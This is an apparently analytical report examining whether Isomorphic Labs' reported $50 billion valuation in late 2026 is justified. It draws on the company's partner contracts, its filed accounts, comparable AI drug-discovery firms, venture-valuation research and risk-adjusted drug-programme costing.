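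The strict definition is the relevant one for valuing Isomorphic, because the company claims that its models generate molecules chemists would not have found. An approval for zasocitinib would be good news for computational chemistry in general, but it would provide very little evidence about IsoDDE, which works differently and did not exist when Nimbus identified the compound.

Some uses of AI fall outside all these definitions. Moderna and Merck are using AI in a phase 3 trial to choose targets in each cancer patient's tumour. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls this the most notable late-stage application but classes it as decision-making for individual patients rather than drug development.

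### Wrong targets and better molecules

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* sets out an explanation that fits most of this evidence. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how long it stays in the blood. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology. If AI has so far been good at designing molecules but no better than other methods at choosing targets, AI drugs should do well in phase 1 and about average in phase 2, as they did in the 2024 count. PitchBook's alternative explanation, that the phase 1 results may reflect better target selection, is less plausible because a drug can pass phase 1 while acting on a target that has nothing to do with the disease.

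Exscientia used AI to design EXS21546, a cancer drug that blocks the adenosine A2A receptor, which tumours use to suppress immune cells. The drug completed a first trial and moved on to patients with kidney and lung cancer. Exscientia stopped the programme after data from a competitor's drug suggested that blocking this receptor had little effect. Nothing was obviously wrong with the molecule, and a version that bound more tightly would have had the same problem.

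At the FDA's rates, about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 reach phase 3. If AI raised phase 1 success from 70 to 88 percent and changed nothing else, 29 would. If it instead doubled phase 2 success to 66 percent, 46 would. The second gain is several times the first, but there is no good evidence yet that anyone has doubled phase 2 success.

A 2026 paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery reached a similar judgement, calling AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", according to Primack and Rychlewski. They report that AI drugs run into the same phase 2 bottleneck as others, largely because the data on cells are too sparse in some cases and too messy in most. Robert Nelsen of the investment firm Arch Venture Partners told them that the field needs more data for models of biology, but that he expects AI to disrupt the industry once those data are available. If he is right, Isomorphic's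 success in phase 2 may depend more on the Biohub project it is helping to fund than on another improvement in predicting structures.

In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) adds that faster design could make matters worse for a while. He compares AI to a fast car in a queue for a toll booth, since every drug still has to wait for phase 2. Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, made a related argument in October. He expects an abundance of candidates to lower the industry's productivity in the near term, because companies will have more drugs to test and no better way of knowing which ones will work. Isomorphic would face the same problem if it achieved its ambition of "hundreds of drugs a year".

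Companies like Isomorphic can fairly argue that better design software could also improve the choice of targets. Drug developers choose among the targets that chemists can reach, and may pass over the one with the best biological evidence because no molecule will bind to it. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that mutations in a gene called KRAS drive many lung, bowel and pancreatic cancers, but the protein seemed to have no usable pocket. In 2013, chemists found one in a common mutant form by experiment, and in 2021 the FDA approved the first drug to use it, sotorasib. If software could find ways to bind more proteins like KRAS, companies could spend less on doubtful targets that happen to be easy to reach. Their success rate in phase 2 would then rise, even though the software did not model disease.

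The molecule can also affect whether a drug succeeds in phase 2. A drug may fail there because side effects keep the dose too low, or because it blocks only part of its target's activity, and developers may then wrongly blame the target. The strongest clinical evidence for the reply is a trial in 606 people that compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu. It shows how much a new drug can improve on an approved one with the same target.

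The reply is weak because few proteins are like KRAS, which decades of genetic evidence had linked to cancer before anyone could drug it. Most proteins that chemists have been unable to target have never had a drug tested against them in people, so developers know less about them than about familiar targets. A company that uses better software to pursue them lowers the risk that it can't make a suitable molecule, but accepts a higher risk that acting on the protein won't treat the disease. It will learn in phase 2 whether that trade was worthwhile. How good the trade is for Isomorphic depends on which proteins its 20 programmes target, and it has not disclosed any of those targets.

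## What drug companies have paid for Isomorphic's work

Four large drug companies are paying for Isomorphic's work, so they know some of its targets. Eli Lilly and Novartis signed first, followed by Johnson & Johnson. The American company Merck, known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, became the fourth on 19 November 2026, two days after Isomorphic announced its $5 billion round. These companies see results that Isomorphic does not publish, and they employ chemists who can judge the quality of a molecule.

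| Contract | Announced | Targets | Paid on signing | Maximum milestones | Royalties on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Several, number undisclosed | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits (percent) |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Three | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits (percent) |
| Novartis expansion | February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | Same terms as the original | Same terms as the original | Same terms as the original |
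| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Merck | November 2026 | One, in cancer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Tiered, rates undisclosed |

### Lilly and Novartis

Lilly was Isomorphic's first partner. According to Isomorphic Labs (2024), the two companies are looking for small molecules against "multiple targets" from Lilly's development programmes. Lilly paid $45 million at the start and could pay another $1.7 billion if milestones are met.

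The Novartis contract is similar, but slightly more of its detail is public. Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024), a notice from the law firm that advised Isomorphic, states that the contract covers three targets and that Novartis pays some of the research costs. Novartis's payments for each target are therefore $12.5 million upfront and up to $400 million in milestones.

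In both contracts the royalties are tiered, which means that the percentage rises with sales. Suppose that a partner owes 5 percent on the first $500 million of a drug's annual sales, 8 percent on the next $500 million and 11 percent on anything above that. If the drug sold $2 billion in a year, Isomorphic would receive $175 million. (The tiers are invented, but they fit the range that Goodwin gives for Novartis.)

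A year later, Isomorphic Labs (2025) said Novartis had agreed to add up to three research programmes "on the same financial terms as the original agreement". On the simplest reading, Novartis would pay another $37.5 million upfront and up to another $1.2 billion in milestones if it added all three. But Novartis could add fewer, and neither company has said how many it has started.

### Why "nearly $3 billion" is a ceiling

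When Isomorphic announced its first two contracts, with Lilly and Novartis, it said they could be worth nearly $3 billion to the company, excluding royalties. Of that, $2.9 billion was possible milestone payments. The two companies paid only $82.5 million on signing, or 2.8 percent of the total. Lilly paid 2.6 percent of its contract's potential value upfront, and Novartis paid 3.0 percent.

Some later reports did not separate upfront payments from milestone payments. pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt* says Eli Lilly and Novartis "together pledged almost $3 billion", but they will pay that much only if every milestone is met. Endpoints News' *Alphabet's Isomorphic inks first pharma deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis* listed the amounts separately in its headline, as $83 million upfront and $2.9 billion in milestones.

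Isomorphic has not published the schedule of milestones. Contracts of this kind normally attach small payments to early steps, such as the partner accepting a molecule as a candidate, and the largest ones to regulatory approval and annual sales. To collect the whole $1.2 billion from Novartis, Isomorphic would probably need an approved drug that sells well for each of the three original targets. Even if it got a drug into trials for all three, the average success rates from the FDA imply a chance of about 18 percent that at least one would get through phase 3, and of about one in 4,000 that all three would. (This assumes that the three succeed or fail independently.)

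The maximum payments are also small compared with the reported valuation. If Lilly and Novartis paid every milestone, the $3 billion would be 6 percent of $50 billion. Adding the full value of the Novartis expansion would bring it to about 8 percent. The payments would arrive over a decade or more, and any royalties would be extra.

### Johnson & Johnson and Merck

The two contracts from 2026 divide the work more sharply. In the Johnson & Johnson partnership, Isomorphic makes predictions and designs drugs on the computer, while Johnson & Johnson takes the programmes forward and runs the laboratory tests, so it finds out for itself whether the designs work (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The partnership also covers more than one type of drug, so it will test whether IsoDDE's good scores on antibodies carry over to new designs. Neither company appears to have disclosed what Johnson & Johnson is paying.

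Merck's contract is narrower, covering small molecules against a single cancer target "of strategic importance", according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Merck supplies datasets for the software to use, and Isomorphic delivers molecular designs. Merck then takes over preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales. It paid an undisclosed amount upfront and will owe more if the project reaches research, development, regulatory and commercial milestones.

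Merck's data could be worth more to Isomorphic than its cash. The data probably include measurements on many compounds that failed, which a model needs in order to learn what does not bind. Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, describes the Merck material as "selected high-quality proprietary datasets", so Merck is not sharing its whole archive. It is not public whether Isomorphic may train its general models on these data or only use them for this one target. If it may keep what the models learn, each new partner makes IsoDDE better for the next; otherwise, the data help with only one project.

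If the project produces a good drug, Merck's data and chemists will have contributed to it, so outsiders will not be able to tell how well IsoDDE would have done alone. Robinson quotes George Addona, who heads discovery at Merck's research laboratories, as saying that success with AI depends on close coordination between the laboratory and the computer work.

One unusually favourable term gives Isomorphic the option to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. An ordinary contract fixes the designer's royalty rate at signing, however good the molecule turns out to be. Isomorphic can decide later whether to put more of its own money behind the drug, and it will know much more by then if the deadline falls after the first results from human trials. The option would be of little use to a company short of cash, but Isomorphic has just raised $5 billion.

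Isomorphic published the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis but not the one from Merck. Companies like to publicise large sums, so the Merck payment was probably not very large. But Isomorphic needed the money less in 2026 than in 2024, and may have accepted a smaller payment to get the co-funding option and the data.

### Revenue, costs and losses

Little of this money appeared at first in the accounts that Isomorphic's British company files at Companies House. The company reported no revenue from sales for 2023, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). It did record about $583,000 of operating income from the Lilly and Novartis contracts, signed in the last quarter of that year. This was probably the first part of the upfront payments, because accountants spread such payments over the years of work they cover.

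| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | £12 million | £49 million |
| Staff costs | £7 million | £20 million |
| Loss after tax | £17 million | £60 million |
| Employees | 43 | 71 |

Isomorphic received the upfront payments, which BioPharma Dive puts at more than $82 million. At the exchange rate of early 2024, that was about £65 million, slightly more than the company's loss for 2023. Two of the world's largest drug companies had therefore paid enough to keep the 71-person company running for about a year.

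Endole lists Isomorphic's 2024 turnover as "unreported", which does not mean it was zero. But the loss can be estimated from the balance sheet. Isomorphic's net assets, meaning what it owns minus what it owes, rose by £110 million during the year, to £123 million. Its parent had put in £182 million for new shares, so the company must have lost about £72 million. The same method works for the earlier years. The £89 million of shares issued in 2021, minus the losses of £17 million and £60 million, leaves £12 million, which matches its net assets at the end of 2023.

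If that estimate is right, the loss grew by about a fifth in 2024 while the number of employees grew by three-quarters, to 125. Income from the partners probably paid for some of the hiring. The British company's accounts may also leave out the costs of other parts of the group, such as the American office.

The 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026, but their figures do not seem to have been widely reported. They should show whether the Novartis expansion brought in much money. Costs have certainly risen since 2024, and the company must expect them to rise a great deal further, because $5 billion would last more than 50 years at the 2024 rate of loss.

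Isomorphic's current sales provide almost no support for its valuation. Even if the company had counted the whole $82.5 million from Lilly and Novartis as revenue in a single year, $40 billion would be about 485 times that revenue, and $50 billion would be about 600 times. The actual multiple is likely to be higher because the payments cover several years of work. The valuation could still be right, since a company without a product can be worth a lot.

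### How much the partners are risking

In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs described its first two partnerships as "testament to" its approach to drug design and its progress. The partnerships are better evidence than the company's own statements, because the partners have scientists who can examine the designs and no reason to impress Isomorphic's investors. But Lilly and Novartis signed before AlphaFold 3 was published and more than two years before the IsoDDE report. They were relying on the record of the team behind AlphaFold 2 and a preview of its next model, so their first payments are weak evidence about the software that investors were valuing in November.

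The Novartis expansion is more persuasive, because Novartis had seen the work from inside for a year before agreeing to it. Fiona Marshall, its president of biomedical research, says in Isomorphic Labs' *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations* that the partners had explored "new chemical spaces" that traditional methods could not reach. She praises the novelty of the molecules but does not say that they work, and a partner quoted on a company's website will always be polite. Still, Novartis could have let the contract run without adding to it. Lilly has not announced an expansion, though its contract may have had room for more targets from the start.

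The amounts are small for companies of this size. Robinson reports that Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in approximately $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $92 million a day, more than Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic on signing. A large drug company can spend $12.5 million on a target without being convinced that the software works, as long as it thinks there is a reasonable chance.

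The partners also seem to have chosen targets on which they had little to lose. Rebecca Paul, who works on drug design at Isomorphic, says that exceptional scientists have spent ten years or more on some of them. A company whose own chemists are stuck risks little by paying someone else to try. But if IsoDDE produced a good molecule for a protein that Novartis had worked on for a decade without success, the result would be impressive, because it would be hard to argue that the target was easy.

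The partners are committing more than their upfront payments. Johnson & Johnson has to set aside laboratory capacity to test Isomorphic's designs, and Merck is sharing data it would not give to a competitor. Research managers do not give up their chemists' time for a project they consider hopeless. The total cost to a partner may well be several times the upfront payment, but it is still modest compared with the cost of a single phase 3 trial.

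Isomorphic's partners also work with others. Novartis signed contracts in 2024 with Generate Biomedicines and Schrödinger, both of which design drugs by computer. Merck has more than 15 cancer drug candidates of its own, and in February 2026 it agreed with Mayo Clinic, the American hospital system, to use patient and genetic data in AI research. Mayo supplies data and doesn't compete with Isomorphic, but the agreement shows that Merck is spreading its AI work across several partners. Merck has a strong reason to try many approaches at once because Keytruda's patents are approaching expiry.

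Earlier AI companies also had impressive partners. Exscientia, whose failed drugs included DSP-1181 and EXS21546, signed contracts with GSK and Sanofi and raised more than $600 million before listing its shares in 2021. It laid off a quarter of its staff in 2024, and Recursion bought it later that year for $688 million, according to Sifted. The contracts showed that Exscientia's partners, who were as well informed as Isomorphic's, thought its technology was worth trying. They were probably right, but the contracts did not protect Exscientia's shareholders.

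### No announced milestone

A milestone payment would be stronger evidence than a new contract, because the partner pays it for a result. Neither Isomorphic nor any of its partners appears to have announced one. Isomorphic reported preclinical results with partners in November, but it has not said which partners or molecules were involved or whether the results led to a payment.

Isomorphic may have received milestone payments that were never announced. Small biotech companies announce milestones because the news moves their share price, but Isomorphic has no traded shares. Early research milestones are often about $5 million or $10 million, which would be too small for Alphabet, Lilly or Novartis to report separately.

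The silence is more notable because Isomorphic aimed to work faster than usual. In 2024, Hassabis told the Financial Times that he hoped to cut the discovery stage, before preclinical testing, from an average of five years to two, Sifted reported. The Lilly and Novartis contracts were nearly three years old in November 2026. If Isomorphic had met that goal on even one of their targets, the partner should by then have had a molecule in formal preclinical tests. Drug companies often keep such progress quiet for competitive reasons, so the silence doesn't show whether a partner has such a molecule or the projects are taking the usual five years.

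A partner taking one of the molecules into human trials would be a clearer sign, because the partner would then be spending much more on the drug than it paid Isomorphic upfront.

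## What investors pay for similar companies, and what such prices show

Isomorphic's income from its partners cannot explain a valuation of about $50 billion. That price is also very high compared with what investors pay for similar companies.

### Companies with a known price

The table compares Isomorphic's reported valuation with those of three established drug makers and four other companies that design drugs with AI. The listed companies' values are rounded and based on share prices at the end of 2025, except Insilico's, which is based on its listing price that December. These values are nearly a year older than Isomorphic's, so the comparison is rough.

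| Company | Approximate value | Date | Most advanced drug at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | $50 billion (reported) | November 2026 | Preclinical |
| argenx | $50 billion | December 2025 | On sale |
| Takeda | $45 billion to $50 billion | December 2025 | On sale |
| Biogen | $25 billion | December 2025 | On sale |
| Recursion | $2 billion | December 2025 | Phase 2 |
| Insilico | Just under $2 billion | December 2025 | Phase 2 |
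| Schrödinger | $1.3 billion | December 2025 | Phase 1 |
| Chai Discovery | $1.3 billion | December 2025 | Preclinical |

The European biotech company argenx is probably the most useful comparison among the three drug makers, because it earns nearly all its revenue from one medicine. It started in 2008 and won its first approval in December 2021, for Vyvgart, a treatment for a disease that weakens the muscles. By 2025, Vyvgart's sales had reached about $4 billion a year. Investors are valuing Isomorphic at roughly what argenx was worth after reaching that level of sales.

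Takeda sells about $30 billion of drugs a year. At the end of 2025, $50 billion would have bought all of its shares, which are cheap for a company of that size partly because Takeda must repay heavy debts before shareholders get anything. That price would have included zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now close to approval. Takeda bought the drug from Nimbus in 2023, after a mid-stage trial had shown that it worked, for $4 billion upfront and up to $2 billion more if sales were high enough. Isomorphic does not yet have a drug at that stage, and $50 billion would buy about a dozen of them at the upfront price Takeda paid.

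The gap with other AI companies is even wider. Isomorphic's reported valuation is about 25 times that of Recursion or Insilico, and nearly 40 times that of Schrödinger. Even if all four AI companies in the table had since tripled in value, their combined value would be less than half of $50 billion. Schrödinger earns most of its revenue by selling simulation software to drug companies, so its price suggests that stock market investors do not value good design software very highly on its own.

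Clinical progress explains little of the difference in valuations. Chai had no drug in trials and was worth about as much as Schrödinger, which did. One reason may be that trials also produce failures. Several of Recursion's drugs have failed, while Isomorphic has no trial results yet. Isomorphic's investors would presumably answer that the older companies developed their drugs with weaker software, so those companies' results are a poor guide to what IsoDDE can do.

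For some private companies, the amount raised is the only useful guide to their value. Xaira, an American company, started in 2024 with more than $1 billion in commitments from investors. Chai raised another $400 million in July 2026, according to Dina. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Boltz announced a $110 million Series A on 18 November, the day after Isomorphic's announcement. If Chai and Boltz each sold between 10 and 20 percent of their shares, which is common, the rounds imply valuations of about $2 billion to $4 billion for Chai and $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion for Boltz.

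Boltz gives its main models away, so its business is not much like Isomorphic's. But it says it has partnerships with six of the 20 largest drug companies, two more partners than Isomorphic has announced. Andreessen Horowitz invested in both companies' rounds that week, so its investment in Isomorphic doesn't show that it prefers Isomorphic to Boltz. Investing in both is sensible for a fund that believes in AI drug design but is unsure which company will win.

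### The AI laboratories move into drug discovery

Biotech companies may be the wrong comparison if investors see Isomorphic mainly as an AI company. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also moved into drug discovery in 2026.

In April, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a young AI biotech company that had kept its work private. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the price was roughly $400 million, and Dogum adds that Anthropic paid in shares. In July, Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, which had one full-time employee. It announced the purchase on 27 October without giving a price. Mithril's founder had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea for a treatment to first results in mice in less than 18 months, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026).

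Mithril's two programmes are for rare inherited diseases in which muscle cells lose their connection to the surrounding tissue. The treatment is an antibody that binds to the cell with one arm and the tissue with the other. In the mouse experiment, four of eight untreated animals died, compared with one in the group on the highest dose. If that group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable about one time in seven. The treated mice also had about twice the grip strength, which is more encouraging. 刘 (2026) reports in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* that Anthropic expects a human trial at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Isomorphic should therefore reach human trials first.

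Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) also describes research partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines. Much of this work is outside molecular design. For example, Enveda, a biotech company, used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. According to 刘, Claude found all 11 problems human reviewers had found and flagged seven other possible problems, and the review took under three hours instead of more than 25. Time savings like these would help any drug company, but as 刘 points out, they don't show that more drugs will succeed in trials.

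OpenAI has concentrated on tools. In April it launched GPT‑Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, and since September it has offered the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). On 20 October it announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio for an undisclosed price. Orchestra's AI agents monitor studies, track development timelines and look for likely delays. OpenAI plans to combine them with GPT‑Rosalind so that scientists can manage a drug project as well as make discoveries. Mills names Novo Nordisk and Moderna among OpenAI's partners.

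For now, the two laboratories compete with Isomorphic mainly for drug companies' attention and budgets. Nine of the ten largest drug companies are Anthropic customers, and each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which 刘 cites. By most rankings, all four of Isomorphic's partners are in the top ten, so at least three are probably paying Anthropic too. But $100,000 is trivial for such companies, and they can easily use Claude for documents and Isomorphic for molecules.

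Anthropic's own drug programmes are unlikely to compete with Isomorphic's. They target diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, and the company wants the first-hand experience partly to improve its tools. Isomorphic works on cancer and immune disease, where successful drugs sell for billions. OpenAI is a closer competitor because it backs Chai. ByteDance may be the closest of the technology companies, as its spin-off Anew Labs works on structure prediction and antibody design. 刘 relays reports that Anew raised about $290 million at a valuation of around $1.5 billion, less than 4 percent of Isomorphic's.

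A more serious threat is that general AI models might learn to do most of what IsoDDE does, perhaps by running open programs such as Boltz's. Someone at XtalPi, a Chinese company that combines AI with automated laboratories, told 刘 that the companies that build general AI models still lack private experimental data and the means to make and test molecules. XtalPi sells both, so it has an interest in saying this. The same person said that predicting molecules by computer is no longer the bottleneck. If that is right, it hurts Isomorphic more than Anthropic, because Isomorphic's best published results are in prediction.

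The AI laboratories could also be customers or buyers. In *Big Tech's AI ambitions could be a boon for biotech startups* (Davis, 2026), Luca Giani of the investment firm Alumni Ventures argues that the laboratories' demand for private biological data could bring independent biotech companies new revenue and financing. Isomorphic is badly placed to benefit because it does not appear to license its software and its parent, Alphabet, competes directly with both laboratories. Alphabet would probably have to agree to any sale, and the only reported purchase price, $400 million, is less than 1 percent of $50 billion. The prospect of being bought by an AI laboratory may support the prices of companies like Chai, but it should add very little to Isomorphic's.

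### How a few buyers set a price

The price of a listed share comes from thousands of people buying and selling, including some who profit if the price falls. In a private round, the company chooses its investors, and those who think the price is too high stay out. In an invented example, 20 funds estimate a company's value, and their estimates run evenly from $12 billion to $60 billion. If the four most optimistic funds have enough money to fill the round, the company can sell shares at a $50 billion valuation even though the average estimate is $36 billion. The November investors bought about a tenth of Isomorphic, and nobody had to find buyers for the other nine-tenths at the same price.

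Alphabet's investment is even weaker evidence of Isomorphic's value. When an investor pays too much for new shares, the excess benefits the existing shareholders, including Alphabet. If Alphabet owned 80 percent of Isomorphic before the round (again an invented figure), it would still own roughly 80 cents of every dollar it overpaid. Overpaying would therefore cost Alphabet much less than it would cost Greenoaks or Sequoia. Alphabet may also be investing to keep Hassabis in the group or to learn how to apply its AI to biology.

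Thrive and the other earlier investors are in between, because they paid the new price for their new shares but can also report a higher value for their old ones. Venture capital funds typically revalue everything they hold in a company at the price of its latest round.

### Why a headline valuation overstates a company's worth

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. The most common protection is a right to their money back, ahead of the ordinary shareholders, if somebody buys the company or it closes down. They can give up that right and convert to ordinary shares when conversion pays more. If investors put in an amount *I* at a post-money valuation *P*, and another company later buys the business for *X*, they receive the larger of two sums:

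*I*/*P* × *X*, if they convert, or the smaller of *I* and *X*, if they do not.

Isomorphic has not published the terms of its shares, but an example using its reported numbers shows the effect. With $5 billion invested at a $50 billion valuation, the new investors own 10 percent. If a buyer later paid $80 billion for Isomorphic, they would convert to ordinary shares and receive $8 billion. If the buyer paid only $20 billion, converting would bring them $2 billion, so they would take back their $5 billion and lose nothing, even though the company's value had fallen by 60 percent. The owners of the other 90 percent would share the remaining $15 billion. (This leaves out any protections for earlier investors.) A preferred share is therefore worth more than an ordinary one, but the headline valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same.

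Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured how much difference this makes for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the rights of each class of shares from the companies' legal filings, simulated what each company might eventually sell for, and calculated what the newest shares would receive in each case. What they call the fair value is the company value today at which those expected payments, discounted to the present, equal the price the newest investors paid.

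On average, the reported valuations were 48 percent above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. Almost half the companies, 65 of the 135, had a fair value below $1 billion. The headline price overstated the value of ordinary shares even more, by 56 percent on average.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of the payments company Square. In October 2014, investors bought preferred shares at $15.46 each, which gave Square a headline valuation of $6 billion. Square also promised them at least $18.56 worth of shares for each preferred share if it listed on the stock market. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the company's fair value at $2.2 billion. When Square listed 13 months later, it sold shares at $9, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing. To keep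 its promise, it had to give the 2014 investors $93 million of extra shares.

The size of the overstatement depends heavily on the terms. In the 2017 paper's example, a company sells 10 percent of itself for $100 million, with only the standard protections. Its headline valuation is $1 billion and its fair value is $771 million, so the headline is 30 percent too high. If the new investors are also guaranteed their money back in a stock-market listing, the overstatement rises to 56 percent. A right to twice their money back in a sale raises it to 94 percent. Smaller investments overstate the value more, because a company can more easily repay a small protected claim in full after a bad outcome.

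Isomorphic's round was also for about 10 percent of the company, so scaling up the standard example gives a fair value of just under $39 billion for a headline valuation of $50 billion. The correction could well be smaller for such a large company, because it is more likely to list on the stock market than to find a buyer, and preferred shares normally convert automatically to common shares in a big listing, which removes their protection. Uber's newest investors had few extra rights, and its overstatement was only 12 percent. At that rate, Isomorphic's fair value would be about $45 billion. At the study's average of 48 percent, it would be about $34 billion, but a company that turned investors away probably did not have to offer unusually generous terms.

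These corrections matter less than whether Isomorphic's drugs will work. Gornall and Strebulaev assume that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares, and adjust only for the lower value of the other shares. If Greenoaks and Sequoia were too optimistic about AI drug design, the fair value is too high by about as much as the headline valuation. In a survey that the 2017 paper cites, 91 percent of venture capitalists said that unicorns were overvalued.

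### The investors' case

In Isomorphic Labs' November press release, Neil Mehta of Greenoaks called drug development "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale" and said that Isomorphic's systems predict complex biological behaviour with remarkable accuracy. On this view, a company with accurate enough models can search for medicines systematically. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia called Isomorphic's work "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and pointed to its growing portfolio of drug candidates.

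If they are right, Insilico and argenx are poor comparisons for Isomorphic. An ordinary biotech company owns a few drugs and may collapse if the best one fails. A company with reliable design software could replace a failed drug quickly, learn from the failure, and use each improvement in the software on all its other projects. The potential gain is large because conventional drug development is expensive. 刘 cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the 20 large drug companies it follows spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. The Decoder reports that Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, has said new AI models could cut development from 12 years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8 to 16 percent. Novartis has worked with Isomorphic since 2024, so he has some direct knowledge of its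 technology, though he was talking about AI models in general.

The best evidence for the investors' case is that two firms with no earlier stake led an oversubscribed round, so the price is unlikely to reflect only one fund's enthusiasm. But oversubscription can exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more.

Greenoaks and Sequoia are also mainly technology investors. Isomorphic named no fund that specialises in biotech, though GV and Andreessen Horowitz have experience in the field and some of the unnamed investors may be specialists. Technology investors are used to software companies that grow quickly once the product works, but a drug that works still has to spend years in trials. A specialist might have put more weight on that.

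### Autumn 2026

The round came at the end of a very good year for drug-discovery fundraising, while AI shares were doing badly. Drug-discovery start-ups had raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026, according to a Quartz figure cited in HedgeCo Insights' *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026). If that total includes both of Isomorphic's rounds, the company accounts for 31 percent of it, and fundraising by other start-ups was much less remarkable than the total suggests.

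Biotech investors say they have become choosier. Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, reports that they no longer fund companies just for having an AI label, and that money is moving towards companies with drugs in trials. Isomorphic is an exception, since it raised more than any other company without a drug in trials. Its investors may think it is far better than other AI companies, or they may be applying the AI industry's standards rather than biotech's.

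Investors' standards for AI companies were changing too. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall partly to worries about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors were still willing to fund AI, as Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November, the largest on record, showed. But even Anthropic now has to show that it can keep growing and make a profit, and drug discovery is part of its plan for doing so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*.

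Bloomberg published its figure of about $50 billion on 4 November, the day before the sell-off. Isomorphic still raised the full $5 billion less than two weeks later. Its investors may have agreed the price before the sell-off and kept to it, or they may have used the fall to negotiate a lower one.

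## What would make the company worth $40 billion

The prices of similar companies show what investors will pay, but a drug company's value should also reflect the profits its drugs may earn. Analysts have a standard way to estimate those profits for drugs that are years from sale.

### How to price an unfinished drug

The method is risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV). WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* (2025), a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, calls it the de facto method for biotech companies and their drugs. An analyst estimates what the drug will cost or earn in each year, multiplies each amount by the chance that the project gets that far, reduces it to allow for the wait, and adds up the results:

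rNPV = *R*₀*C*₀ + *R*₁*C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *R*₂*C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *R*ₙ*C*ₙ/(1 + *r*)ⁿ

*C*ₜ is the cash flow in year *t*, counting from today, and is negative when the company spends more than it takes in. *R*ₜ is the probability that the drug is still in development or on sale in that year. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return investors could expect from a comparable investment, and *n* is the last year in which the drug costs or earns anything.

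At a discount rate of 10 percent, $100 million in ten years is worth $38.6 million today, because $38.6 million invested at 10 percent would grow to $100 million by then. If a drug has an 8.5 percent chance of earning that $100 million, the expected value today is $3.3 million. WIPO advises against also raising the discount rate for the risk of failure, because the probabilities already account for that risk.

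The probabilities also apply to costs, because a company whose drug fails in phase 2 never pays for phase 3. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) models drug companies as redoing this calculation before each phase and going ahead only if the expected returns exceed the cost.

### One programme from start to approval

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the length, cost and success rate of each stage from preclinical work onwards, partly from thousands of clinical trial contracts. The table uses the paper's averages across all diseases, in 2018 dollars. Because stages overlap, each length is the time from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

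Their figures leave out most of the time it takes to find a molecule. For that stage, the table uses the five-year average that Hassabis gave in 2024, a cost of $3 million a year, and the generous assumption that chemists always find a molecule worth testing. The last column multiplies each cost by the chance of reaching that stage and discounts the result at 10 percent a year from the stage's midpoint.

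| Stage | Length (months) | Cost | Chance of reaching it | Chance of passing it | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 60 | $15 million | 100% | 100% | $11.8 million |
| Preclinical | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 100% | 68.0% | $6.5 million |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 68.0% | 60.2% | $2.2 million |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 40.9% | 35.9% | $3.3 million |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 14.7% | 65.5% | $4.1 million |
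| FDA review | 16.2 | $2.6 million | 9.6% | 88.3% | $0.1 million |

The whole process takes 14.8 years, and 8.5 percent of programmes end in an approved drug. The expected cost of a programme is about $28 million in today's money.

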